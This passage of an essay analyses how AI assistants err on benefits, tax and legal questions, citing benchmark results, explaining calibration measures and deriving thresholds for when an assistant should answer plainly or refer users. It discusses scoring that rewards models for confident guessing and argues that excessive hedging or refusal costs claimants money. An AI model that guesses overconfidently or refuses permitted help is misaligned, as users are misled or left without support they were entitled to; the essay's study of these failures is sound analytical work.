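A defender of automation could point out that older methods were unreliable too. British officials caused 337,000 overpayments of universal credit in one year, and an official misled Ann Hansen in conversation. Software can also catch errors that staff miss. A later Michigan audit found more than US$245 million in "potentially improper payments" to people who were dead, in prison or in nursing homes, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*. Checking claims against a list of deaths is a sensible job for a computer. An agency trying to be generous can also make expensive mistakes, as the Dutch ministry's unjustified payments show.

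Direct comparisons of error rates are scarce. The Ombudsman found that about 20% of the people Robodebt contacted turned out to owe nothing, similar to the 17% to 25.5% under the manual system in the years he cited. He objected to calling this an error rate, since asking someone to explain a discrepancy is not an error. But if it isn't an error rate, it can't show that Robodebt was as accurate as the staff it replaced. It also leaves out everyone who failed to reply and then paid a false debt.

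Even if the error rate had stayed the same, many more people would have been affected. At 20 per cent, 20,000 checks would have left 4,000 people having to explain themselves although they owed nothing, while 783,000 checks would have left almost 157,000. The department had not provided enough staff to help that many people.

The 43% cut in hours in Arkansas doesn't measure the algorithm's error rate, because the nurses may have allowed some people too many hours. Finding out how often the nurses and the algorithm were wrong would require an independent assessment of each person's needs.

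The objection shows that human decisions aren't always safer. It doesn't excuse these systems, because their worst features were choices that officials could also have made in a manual system, and in the Netherlands largely did. It also suggests a fairer test for an assistant: put the same questions to the assistant and to trained staff, then compare their mistakes and the chances of correcting them. Many of the questions should be about people with irregular work. Robodebt's income averaging was accurate for people on a steady wage, so it would have scored well on a test made up mostly of their cases.

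## How assistants go wrong on questions about rights

"Duty of care" here means taking precautions that suit the mistakes an assistant tends to make. If it often gives last year's income limit, it should check the limit, and if it often assumes facts about the user, it should ask. Since 2025, several groups have tested assistants on questions about benefits, tax, law and money. Most of their scores are for models that companies have since replaced, so the kinds of mistake they found are more useful now than the exact figures.

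### Official information in the UK

In February 2026 the Open Data Institute, a London research organisation, published a test of how well language models answer questions about British public services. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn 2,781 pages of the government's website, GOV.UK, into 22,066 questions with reference answers. The questions imitate the way people ask for advice on forums such as Reddit. The researchers tested 11 models without web search, using 7,355 of these questions for most models and 500 for the four ChatGPT models.

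Another model split each answer into claims and compared them with the facts in the reference answer. If the reference contains four facts and supports four of an assistant's five claims, the assistant's precision (the share of its claims that are supported) is 4/5, or 0.8. Its recall (the number of supported claims divided by the number of reference facts, capped at 1) is 4/4, or 1. The score combines the two as 2 × 0.8 × 1 / (0.8 + 1), which is about 0.89.

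Average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures are now out of date, and they aren't percentages of correct answers. A true claim counted against a model if the reference answer didn't mention it. But the marking may also have been generous. Claude Haiku's answers contained nearly 17 more claims on average than the reference answers, yet its score implies that the marker counted at least 77% of its claims as supported. The marker was a small model, though people who checked a sample mostly agreed with it.

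The models almost never declined to answer. The highest refusal rate was 1.4%, and some of the refusals the researchers counted were probably classification errors. The Open Data Institute concludes that "no advice is better than bad advice" for these questions. That seems too strong, because someone who gets no answer may also fail to claim a benefit. But some of the wrong answers were worse than no answer. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, answered that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate, which would have put a parent who followed the advice through needless expense and stress.

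### Consumer and financial questions

The consumer group Which? put 40 common questions to six AI tools in September 2025, according to MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?* TechRound lists the scores, which ranged from 71% for Perplexity to 55% for Meta AI, with ChatGPT at 64%. The scores reflect the tools as they were then, and they combined accuracy with clarity, usefulness, relevance and ethical responsibility, so a clear answer could score well despite a mistake. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1279* records some of the mistakes, including wrong tax rules and referrals to expensive refund services.

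The newest large test is Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (September 2026). Saturn sells AI software to financial advisers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary chatbots perform badly. It asked 18 models 121 questions about matters such as pensions, tax and debt, and repeated each question five times because answers vary. Randall's *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (2026) reports that the 17 models that were current at the time passed 43% of the time. Their pass rate was 54% on the easiest questions and 12% on the hardest, which involved several interacting tax rules.

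The pass mark was strict, since an answer had to include every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. More than half of the failures were omissions. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures and outdated ones 2.3%, or roughly 3.5% and 1.3% of all answers. The headline that chatbots are "wrong" 57% of the time therefore exaggerates how often they state something false. But an omission can be just as harmful, for example when a dismissed worker isn't told about a 21-day limit.

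Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best average in the Open Data Institute's test but the worst result of any free model in Saturn's, where it failed 82% of the time. The tests used different questions and different marking. The institute gave partial credit for each supported claim, while Saturn failed an answer for a single gap. Saturn's standard is often more realistic for someone about to act, because getting everything else right doesn't make up for a missing deadline. Chen (2026), in *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time*, reports that one of Haiku's answers about a pension could have led to a £17,500 tax charge.

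### What the user said earlier, and in which words

An assistant may also answer the same question differently for different people. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added an identical question to the end of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots. They knew the users' gender, age and ethnicity, so they could check whether the answers varied with these traits. One hundred of the questions concerned 50 US government benefits, with one eligible and one ineligible person for each. Another hundred concerned legal rights. The models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, could answer only yes or no.

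Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary people than men that they qualified for a benefit, although gender made no difference to eligibility. On legal rights, however, Llama 3 gave women and non-binary people more favourable answers than men. The average shifts by gender and ethnicity were small, roughly a tenth of a unit of log odds or less, which would move a 50% chance of a "yes" by about 2.5 percentage points. Kearney and colleagues also set each legal question in the US city where the model was least certain, which makes differences easier to find, and some users may have stated their identity outright. Both models are old, but the OECD's *AI Chatbots Give Inconsistent and Biased Financial Advice, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a newer study in which the advice of seven chatbots varied with the user's race or gender.

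The user's choice of words can matter even more when software has to find the right rule before the model answers. For *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap*, Sapru (2026) collected 51 rules on American benefits and wrote 25 questions, each in both official and everyday language. An official version might ask about crisis assistance under the Low Income Home Energy Assistance Program, while the everyday version asks for help because "my heat is about to get shut off".

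A standard keyword search placed the right rule among the top five results for all 25 official versions of the questions but only 11 of the everyday ones. This was because the official versions shared 63% of their important words with the rule, compared with 11% for the everyday versions. Adding a short list of equivalents, such as "food stamps" for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, raised the number of everyday versions that succeeded from 11 to 20. This is probably the most such a list could achieve, because Sapru wrote the list and the questions by the same process.

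All three search methods in the study relied on matching words. Many assistants use methods that compare meanings, or have the model rephrase the question before searching, and they may do much better. The study also tested only the search step, so it doesn't show how many users would have received a wrong answer. But a deployer that tests its assistant only with questions written by its staff could easily miss the problem.

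### Advice that is right on paper

Legally correct advice can hurt the person who follows it. For example, a care worker whose visa depends on her employer might ask what to do about unpaid wages. An assistant could correctly tell her to file a claim, but she could then lose her job and her right to stay in the country.

*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 400 messages from imaginary people in positions like this, based on reports by the United Nations and human rights groups. Each message leaves out the main constraint but contains clues to it. A judge model scored the replies from 1 to 5 on several points, including whether the person could follow the reply's advice and whether doing so would be safe.

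Every model was better at recognising the person's situation than at giving advice the person could use. In one case, a woman in a Middle Eastern country was under pressure to marry the man who had raped her, and models suggested she call the local police. In another, a child trapped in debt bondage at a Pakistani brick kiln was advised to communicate clearly with his father and practise mindfulness.

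Newer models gave much more practical advice but were not much safer. GPT-6.1-Sol, the best performer overall, scored 4.17 for practicality, up from 2.75 for GPT-5.5, but only 3.08 for safety, up from 2.59. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 3.63 for practicality, up from 2.92 for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its safety score was slightly lower than Sonnet's. GPT-6.1-Sol also had the highest score for tone, at 4.76, so a user could not have judged the safety of its advice by how caring it sounded.

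Only about 11% of the scenarios take place in Europe or other high-income regions, and many are far more extreme than a typical question about overtime, so the results can't show how often ordinary advice about work is unsafe. On a subset of replies, though, the judge model's assessments closely matched those of people from the regions concerned. Assistants could also make the same underlying mistake anywhere, by assuming that the user can complain, leave or appeal without being punished.

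### Six kinds of error

The mistakes in these tests fall into six kinds, and one answer can contain several. The example of an outdated rule comes from a commercial report by 5W and Haute Wealth, described in InvestmentNews' *AI platforms are giving ultra-wealthy families flawed financial answers, study finds*.

| Kind of error | Example | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated rule | Chatbots gave wealthy families old guidance on estates (InvestmentNews) | Checking the current rule |
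| Wrong jurisdiction | Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland, where it isn't (Open Data Institute) | Checking which rules apply where she lives |
| Wrong date or threshold | Chatbots advised British savers to pay more than the legal limit into an ISA, a tax-free savings account (AI Incident Database) | Checking the figure |
| Missing personal fact | Qwen3-32B gave a small charity the standard tax deadline without asking about its legal form, which determines the deadline (Open Data Institute) | Asking one question |
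| Invented detail | GPT-OSS-20B told someone caring for an orphaned child that Guardian's Allowance was only for guardians of a child who had died (Open Data Institute) | Comparing the answer with the official conditions |
| Right on paper, unsafe for this person | Models sent a woman under pressure to marry her rapist to the local police (Iranmanesh and colleagues) | Asking what would happen if she did this |

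### What stronger models, search and instructions can fix

Stronger models make fewer mistakes overall. In Saturn's test, paid models failed 49% of the time and free ones 63%. Claude Opus 5 did best, failing 39% of the time overall but 67% on the hardest questions. Newer models have come out since September and may do better. Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) reports that some models failed 99% of the harder questions. People who can't afford an adviser are also likely to use free models, which fail more often.

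Search should help most with outdated rules, thresholds and invented conditions, because the correct version is usually on an official page. It can't find out where the user lives or what her manager said to her. Outdated rules caused few of the failures in Saturn's test, and correcting all of them and nothing else would have lowered the failure rate by only about one percentage point. The UK government's assistant, GOV.UK Chat, links its answers to official guidance and, according to the Government Digital Service (2026), "does not attempt to provide advice". This restriction avoids some errors but leaves users to work out how the guidance applies to them.

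Better instructions have had mixed results. When Majithia and colleagues showed each model three sample answers to imitate, six models wrote less, and five of those six became less accurate, by 0.6 to 4.5 points out of 100. Those are older models, and four others wrote more and improved. MIT Sloan describes a 2026 study in which more structured requests improved the financial advice of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, though the models still adjusted investments too rarely.

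The most promising instruction for questions about rights is probably to ask for missing facts before answering, but these tests are poorly designed to measure its value because they mark only the reply to a single message. An assistant that asked the charity about its legal form would have scored badly because its reply contained no deadline. A provider that trained its models to do well on such tests could therefore make them worse advisers.

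### Why an average says little about one question

In the Open Data Institute's test, ChatGPT 5.2 (now an old model) had an average score of 0.81 but a median of 0.96, so at least half of its answers were nearly perfect. Some of the others must have been very bad. The average and the spread would have been almost the same if 85% of the answers had scored 0.96 and the rest zero. The good answers don't help a user who gets a bad one, and she may have no way of telling that it is bad.

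The average also depends on how the questions were chosen. Which? used search trends to pick the 15 questions for a later test of free chatbots. This is a sensible way to find out what most people will experience, but it leaves out people with unusual problems. The Open Data Institute generated the same number of questions from each web page, so a page that thousands of people need counts as much as one that hardly anyone reads. Pages where a mistake would be expensive also get no extra weight.

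Unusual questions tend to get worse answers. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that answer quality in the institute's test varied particularly on specialised or less common queries. Two likely reasons are that models were trained on less text about rare rules and that unusual circumstances often involve several rules at once, as in Saturn's hardest questions. People who ask unusual questions often have more to lose. For example, the few people who need Guardian's Allowance are raising a child whose parents have died.

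Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant about a benefit. For 950 of them the question is routine, the assistant is wrong 2% of the time, and each mistake costs £100. For the other 50, whose circumstances are complicated, it is wrong 30% of the time, and each mistake costs £3,000. The assistant is right for 96.6% of users, but the routine mistakes cost £1,900 in total and the others cost £45,000, so 5% of the users bear about 96% of the loss. An assistant that based its caution on its overall accuracy would be far too confident with those 50 people. Details in the question, such as a recent move between countries, an irregular income or a child who is not the user's own, would be a better guide to how cautious it should be.

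## Calibration, and how sure an assistant should be before answering plainly

It is often possible to estimate how likely an assistant's answer is to be right, even though nobody can tell in advance which answers will be wrong. "Duty of care" here means a standard of conduct: the more a user stands to lose from a mistake, the surer an assistant should be before it answers plainly. To meet that standard, the assistant needs a reliable estimate of how likely its answer is to be right and a rule for acting on that estimate.

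### Measuring calibration

An assistant is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Suppose an assistant answers ten questions about benefits, says it is 70% sure of each answer, and gets seven right. It is perfectly calibrated on those questions, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check, because it gave the three wrong answers the same 70% as the rest.

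Assistant B also gets seven right. It states 90% confidence in five answers, all of which are right, and 60% in the other five, of which two are right. It is less well calibrated than A, but a user who checked only the 60% answers would catch every mistake.

Researchers commonly use two measures of calibration. One is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. B's two groups are equal in size and have gaps of 10 and 20 points, so its error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15.

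The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A's score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21. B's is (5 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.145. Lower is better on both measures.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 70% on all ten | 90% on five, 60% on five |
| Right answers | 7 of 10 | 5 of 5, then 2 of 5 |
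| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.15 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.145 |

The two measures rank the assistants in opposite orders. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns about assistants like A, whose constant confidence gives a calibration error of zero but no information about individual answers. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore also reports how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, B gives the right one higher confidence 86% of the time, counting ties as half. A's figure is 50%, the same as chance.

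A model can also be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated on one topic. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a model that sorted Portuguese-language requests had a calibration error of 0.045 overall but 0.312 on requests about dates and times. These were not legal questions, but a deployer whose users ask about deadlines would want to measure calibration on that topic separately.

### Internal, stated and conveyed confidence

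A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it might write next, and software can use these probabilities to estimate how strongly the model favours one answer over another. The probabilities also affect what some models do. According to *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B tended to decline a question when its confidence fell below about 39%. Users don't normally see the model's confidence.

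Stated confidence is the number a model writes when someone asks how sure it is, and it can differ from the model's internal confidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six models and found that the models assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. The further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant also made calibration worse. A deployer can correct some of this without retraining the model by having its software present the finished answer as if the user had written it, then ask the model for a probability. This improved calibration by up to 26%.

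The user usually sees only the confidence that the prose conveys. An assistant might have an internal probability of 70% for an answer, state 90% if asked, and write "You don't qualify", which sounds certain. Good calibration of the numbers is no help to her if neither number affects the wording or the decision to answer. (How people read such wording is a separate question, which experiments with users have to settle.)

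### Measurements on legal questions

There appear to be no published calibration scores from 2025 or 2026 for questions about benefits or other public services. The closest recent evidence comes from contract law in India. In early 2026, John, Singh and Panachakel gave 60 cases to the consumer versions of three assistants and asked for a verdict, the legal authority for it and a confidence score from 1 to 10 (*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, 2026).

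| Assistant | Right | Wrong | Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 46 | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 41 | 19 | 19 |

Meta AI gave all of its wrong answers a confidence score of 9 or 10, so a user who checked only its less confident answers would have caught none of the mistakes. All three assistants did worst on ten cases about a law that India amended in 2018. One case depended on a rule that requires at least 30 days' written notice, but Perplexity invented a seven-day period. Someone who relied on that answer would have lost the right to recover their costs.

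John and colleagues treat the last column as a measure of risk, not a formal estimate of calibration. They also told the assistants to answer as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict, which may have raised the scores. Newer models have since replaced the version of ChatGPT they tested. Their study still shows that some widely used assistants could be wrong about the law and give no numerical sign of it.

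*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests, but underconfident on easy ones. If questions about rights follow the same pattern, an assistant will overstate its confidence most on rare questions that involve several rules, where it also makes the most mistakes. Subtracting ten points from every stated probability wouldn't solve this, because it would make the easy answers even more underconfident.

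### Why scoring rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and Georgia Tech attribute the problem partly to how developers score their models. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores better on average (0.1 points) than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular tests the researchers reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit.

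DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday, even though each prompt told it to answer only if it knew. Adding search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model still scores better by guessing than by admitting it doesn't know whenever the search finds nothing useful.

The arithmetic behind the argument about incentives is correct. How much of today's overconfidence comes from scoring is less clear, but training experiments support the idea that scoring contributes. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that rewarding only correct answers during training often makes calibration worse. When they added a Brier score to the reward, both accuracy and calibration improved. The Brier score works because a model minimises its expected penalty by stating its confidence honestly. If an answer has probability p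 of being right and the model states confidence c, the expected penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which is lowest when c equals p.

Kalai and colleagues propose a different change, which developers could add to existing tests. The instructions for each question would state a confidence target, t. A right answer would still earn one point and "I don't know" nothing, but a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

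p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

The expected score from answering is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore improves the expected score only when confidence, p, is higher than the target, t. A target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, a target of 0.75 a penalty of 3 (the paper misprints this as 2), and a target of 0.9 a penalty of 9. A tester can raise the target and see whether the model declines more questions.

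In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models the penalty for a wrong answer and raised it from 0.1 points to 100. At 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but the models kept answering almost everything. Instructing them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made hardly any difference.

Wang and colleagues then had separate software apply the threshold to the models' stated confidence. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-nano's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.69 to almost zero, and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. Those are large improvements, but even with the software's help, all ten models scored below zero, which is what declining every question would have scored. Their stated confidence was still far too high, with Gemini 3 Flash's averaging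 89% on questions it mostly got wrong.

Telling an assistant how confident it must be before answering may work better than telling it the penalty for a wrong answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Gemma 27B declined more questions as the threshold in its instructions rose. But the two studies used different models and questions, so a deployer would have to test this on its own assistant.

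### The threshold for a plain answer

Exam points can represent money. Suppose a woman receives a benefit with an earnings limit and asks an assistant whether she can take extra shifts this month. Let G be what she gains from a right answer now, and L what she loses from a wrong one. If the assistant refers her to an adviser instead, she will probably get the right answer, but too late for most of the shifts. Let H be the value of that referral to her.

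If the assistant's answer has probability p of being right, a plain answer is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. It is better than handing over when this is greater than H, which means when

p > (L + H) / (G + L).

Say that G is £400 and H is £100. If a mistake would cost her £100, deducted from next month's payment, the threshold is 200/500, or 0.40. If going over the limit would end a benefit worth £3,600 to her, the threshold is 3,700/4,000, or 0.925. An assistant that is 80% sure should therefore answer plainly when the possible loss is £100, because the answer is worth £300 to her on average. When the possible loss is £3,600, the same answer loses her £400 on average, so she would be better off with the adviser.

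The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose is a special case in which G is 1, H is 0 and L is t/(1 − t). The general idea is much older. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) set out the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can refuse to classify unclear inputs. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow with the version that refuses when the expected loss from a prediction is greater than the loss from refusing. In the £3,600 case, handing over leaves the woman £300 worse off than a right answer would, and a mistake leaves her £4,000 worse off. The assistant should therefore hand over when the chance of a mistake is above 300/4,000, or 7.5%. This is the same threshold as before, stated as the chance of being wrong instead of the chance of being right.

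Under the formula, the threshold depends on how good the alternative is. If the adviser could see her at once and H rose to £300, the threshold would be 0.975. If the only adviser had no appointments until after a deadline, waiting might cost her £1,000, so H would be −£1,000 and the threshold would fall to 0.65. People with nowhere else to go would therefore get less certain answers. That is uncomfortable, but withholding a fairly good answer from them would be worse. It would be better to find them an adviser sooner.

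The threshold also helps only if the probability the assistant compares with it is accurate. Suppose an assistant states 95% confidence on questions like hers but is right only 85% of the time. It will answer plainly, because 0.95 is above 0.925, and she will lose £200 on average instead of gaining £100 from the adviser. So a deployer should measure calibration on the kinds of question where L is large before using the formula.

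### Asking or checking first

The assistant can usually ask for a missing fact or look up the rule, and it should often do so before deciding whether to answer the question or hand it over.

Take the £3,600 case again, with the assistant 80% sure that she can take the shifts. Its doubt is about whether her employer pays her weekly or monthly, because that affects which earnings count. Suppose that three times out of four her reply will make the assistant 98% sure of its original answer. The other time, it will leave that answer with only a 26% chance of being right. (The figures have to average 80%, and they do: 0.75 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.26 = 0.80.)

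After a helpful reply, a plain answer is worth 0.98 × £400 − 0.02 × £3,600 = £320. After an unhelpful one, the assistant would be 74% sure of the opposite answer, which is still below 92.5%, so it hands over, which is worth £100. If asking costs her £5 worth of time, asking first is worth 0.75 × £320 + 0.25 × £100 − £5 = £260, compared with −£400 for answering at once and £100 for handing over at once. Asking would remain the best choice until it cost her £165.

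When a mistake costs only £100, the same question is less valuable. Answering at once is worth £300. Asking raises that to £355 because the assistant is sure enough to answer either way, assuming that a right "no" is worth as much to her as a right "yes". Asking three or four such questions about every small matter would soon cancel the benefit by taking up the user's time and patience, and some users would leave before getting an answer.

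The same arithmetic applies to looking up the rule, which usually takes only a few seconds of the user's time. A search helps when the doubt is about the rule, such as this year's earnings limit. If the doubt is about her payday, searching the government's website would leave the assistant still 80% sure. The assistant has to work out what it is unsure about before choosing whether to search or ask.

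Sometimes the assistant can reduce L instead. If a dismissed worker files a claim before the deadline, a wrong answer about her chances can no longer make her lose the right to bring it. If her possible loss fell from £3,600 to £100 and the other figures stayed the same, the threshold would drop from 0.925 to 0.40. The assistant could then give her a useful opinion that would have been reckless before she filed.

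### Do higher stakes change what one knows?

The formula treats p and L separately, but people often talk as if high stakes made them less sure. Philosophers have argued about this since 1992, when Keith DeRose published two examples about a bank.

A man and his wife are driving home on a Friday with cheques to pay in, and the queue at the bank is long. He suggests coming back on Saturday and says he knows the bank will be open, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. In a second version, an important cheque will bounce unless they pay in the money before Monday. His wife points out that banks change their hours and asks whether he knows this one will be open. He admits he doesn't, and goes to check. His evidence is the same in both versions, yet both replies seem right.

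DeRose explains this with contextualism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism* (2007) describes as the view that what a speaker means by "knows" depends partly on the speaker's situation, and typically on what is at stake. The man uses a stricter standard when the cheque might bounce, so he can truthfully say "I know" in one conversation and "I don't know" in the other without contradicting himself.

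Jason Stanley, and Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, think that the stakes affect whether someone knows something, not just what the word "know" means. The relevant stakes are how much the person who would act has to lose. Fantl and McGrath describe a traveller in Boston who asks a stranger whether a train stops at Foxboro. The stranger says yes, because someone told him so when he bought his own ticket. That answer seems good enough for a traveller who is just curious, but not for one whose career depends on reaching Foxboro.

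Their argument starts from the premise that if you know something, you can reasonably act on it. The traveller whose career is at risk can't reasonably board without checking, and so doesn't know that the train stops there. The argument is valid, and most people accept something like its premise when they complain, "You knew it was closed, so why did you go?" But it has the strange implication that two people with the same evidence and equally good memories can differ in what they know merely because one of them has more to lose.

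The traditional view avoids that conclusion by holding that knowledge depends on things like truth and evidence, so the man knows in both versions or in neither. Higher stakes change only what he should do and what he can properly say. *Assertion, Knowledge, and Invariant Standards* describes this as an objection to contextualism: saying "I know" when a cheque might bounce could be misleading without being false, because it would suggest there was no need to check.

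Dimmock and Huvenes raise a problem for that reply in *Knowledge, conservatism, and pragmatics*. Once the man hears about the cheque, he might well withdraw his earlier claim to know, not just avoid repeating it. It is hard to see why he would withdraw the claim if it was true all along.

Other critics, Kent Bach and Jennifer Nagel, question whether the man in the examples could stay as confident when the stakes rise. If worry makes him less sure, his belief has changed as well as his situation, and the comparison proves much less. In *Against Contextualism* (2013), Gage rejects contextualism on other grounds but thinks DeRose has a reasonable answer to this challenge.

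For an assistant, the views differ more over words than conduct, because a user with a lot at stake gets much the same help under each. If DeRose is right, "we know that you can take the shifts" might be true when the assistant writes it to a user with £100 at stake and false when it writes it to one with £3,600 at stake, so it should use "know" sparingly. On the view of Stanley, Fantl and McGrath, the relevant stakes are the user's, since an assistant has no benefit to lose. A true answer might give the first user knowledge but leave the second needing better evidence, which the assistant should help her get. On the traditional view, both users may know, but the second should still check before she acts.

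None of these views justifies lowering an assistant's stated probability merely because the stakes are high. An assistant is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often its answers are right, and an answer is no less likely to be right because someone's rent depends on it. If an assistant is right 95% of the time on a type of question but states 85% whenever the sums are large, it is underconfident by ten percentage points on the questions where users most need an accurate figure.

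Lowering the confidence figure out of caution also counts the stakes twice, because the threshold already includes L. At 95%, a plain answer in the £3,600 case is worth £200 on average, twice as much as handing over. An assistant that cut its figure to 85% would fall below the 0.925 threshold and hand over, leaving the woman £100 worse off on average. The assistant should tell her that it is about 95% sure, explain what she could lose if it is wrong, and let her decide whether to spend time checking.

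This makes the results of Wang and colleagues' experiment look slightly better. The models' stated confidence barely changed as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, which was correct. The models failed because their decisions about whether to answer didn't change either.

### When the loss is unknown

One objection to the formula is that the assistant doesn't know L. A £100 deduction can annoy one user and leave another without heating for a week. Kalai and colleagues say a penalty based on real harm would be ideal but impractical, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They recommend stating targets openly, even if the numbers are somewhat arbitrary.

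That is sensible for an exam, where everyone needs the same marking scheme. An assistant in a conversation can do better, and it seldom needs an exact figure. Rearranging the formula gives L = (pG − H) / (1 − p), the loss at which a plain answer and handing over are equally good. With G at £400 and H at £100, an assistant that is 80% sure should answer plainly if a mistake would cost less than £1,100. At 95% the limit is £5,600, and at 99% it is £29,600. So an assistant that is 80% sure only has to judge whether the user could plausibly lose more than £1,100. Losing a job or a year's benefit could obviously cost that much, and a question about the date of a payment usually couldn't.

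The assistant can also ask, "Is there a deadline, and what happens if you miss it?" The answer will often reveal more about L than any general estimate. A deployer that serves one group of users can set cautious defaults for topics where mistakes are expensive, such as settlements, resignations and earnings limits.

Using an average loss for everyone is riskier. If nine users in ten would lose £100 and the tenth £3,600, the average is £450 and the threshold is 550/850, or about 0.65. That would be a fair compromise if the assistant were equally accurate for all of them and couldn't tell them apart. But people with complicated circumstances tend to have more to lose and to get worse answers, so a threshold based on the average would be too low to protect them. When a case shows signs of being complicated, the assistant should raise its estimate of L as well as lower its estimate of p.

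The amount a provider might have to pay is a poor substitute for L, because people who are wrongly told they don't qualify rarely complain. If a provider set its thresholds by that amount, its assistant would be far too ready to tell people not to claim.

### The cost of too much caution

Caution can cost people money too. Someone who reads three paragraphs of warnings and a suggestion to consult a specialist may give up on claiming, and many people in Britain already miss out on support. *Missing Out 2025* (Ghelani, Godoy and Hession, 2025) estimated that £24.1 billion in benefits and discounted bills would go unclaimed in Great Britain in 2025/26, across more than seven million households. The Independent's *Unclaimed benefits reach new high with households missing out on £24 billion* puts the average at £3,428 per household and universal credit's share at £11.1 billion.

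These estimates come from Policy in Practice, a company that sells benefits software, and there is no official figure to compare with the largest one. The DWP's *Income-related benefits* says the department can't currently estimate how many eligible people claim universal credit. It does publish estimates for Pension Credit, which tops up the incomes of poorer pensioners. In the year ending in 2024, 62% of those entitled received it, down from 65%, according to Credit Connect's *Up to £2.5bn Pension Credit goes unclaimed by 950,000 eligible families* (2025). Workplace Journal's *Nearly a million families miss out on £2.6bn in unclaimed pension credit* gives a slightly lower figure of up to 910,000 families, each missing out on about £2,600 a year. The DWP has since released figures for the following year, and a minister referred MPs to them in UK Parliament's *Pensioners* (2026).

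Nobody has shown how much of this money cautious advice would leave unclaimed, and most of the problem is older than AI assistants. Ghelani and colleagues name lack of awareness, complexity and stigma as the main causes. Some people may also decide that a small award isn't worth the trouble. *Unclaimed Support* (2026), which covers 2008 to 2023, found that eligible households with higher incomes and more education were less likely to claim, and that disadvantaged groups claimed more consistently. Still, many people wrongly assume that they don't qualify, and a vague answer doesn't correct them. Encouragement from someone they trust can help. BBC News' *Seven million households missing out on benefits and support* describes how Andrea Paterson persuaded her mother to apply for attendance allowance on her father's behalf. The money helped the couple with rising energy bills.

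The formula can account for this, because H should reflect what users do after the assistant refers them to an adviser. Suppose a pensioner asks about Pension Credit. If she is eligible and applies, she gains £2,600 a year. If she isn't, an honest application wastes perhaps £20 of her time. If only one in ten eligible people told to "speak to an adviser" does so, H is at most £260. The threshold for telling her to apply is then about (20 + 260) / (2,600 + 20), or 0.11.

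An assistant needs to be far more certain before telling her that she doesn't qualify. A correct "no" saves her the £20, but a wrong one costs her £2,600. Even if handing the question over were worth nothing, the threshold would be 2,600/2,620, or more than 99%. An assistant that used a single threshold for all questions about Pension Credit would encourage claims too rarely and discourage them too often.

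Answering "yes" can be risky, however. K, the mother on universal credit, ended up with a large debt after officials told her that her payments were right. The same can happen to someone who is told that she can keep receiving money, or can work more hours without losing it. Encouraging someone to make an honest claim, with all the facts on the form, rarely leads to debt, so an assistant that is only 30% sure that a pensioner qualifies can still tell her how sure it is and plainly recommend that she apply.

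## Which hedges change what people do

A hedge protects a user only if she acts differently because of it. "Duty of care" here means a standard of conduct under which an assistant should word its answers so that people follow the right ones and check the wrong ones. An experiment on American food benefits suggests that even trained staff find it hard to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### The caseworker experiment

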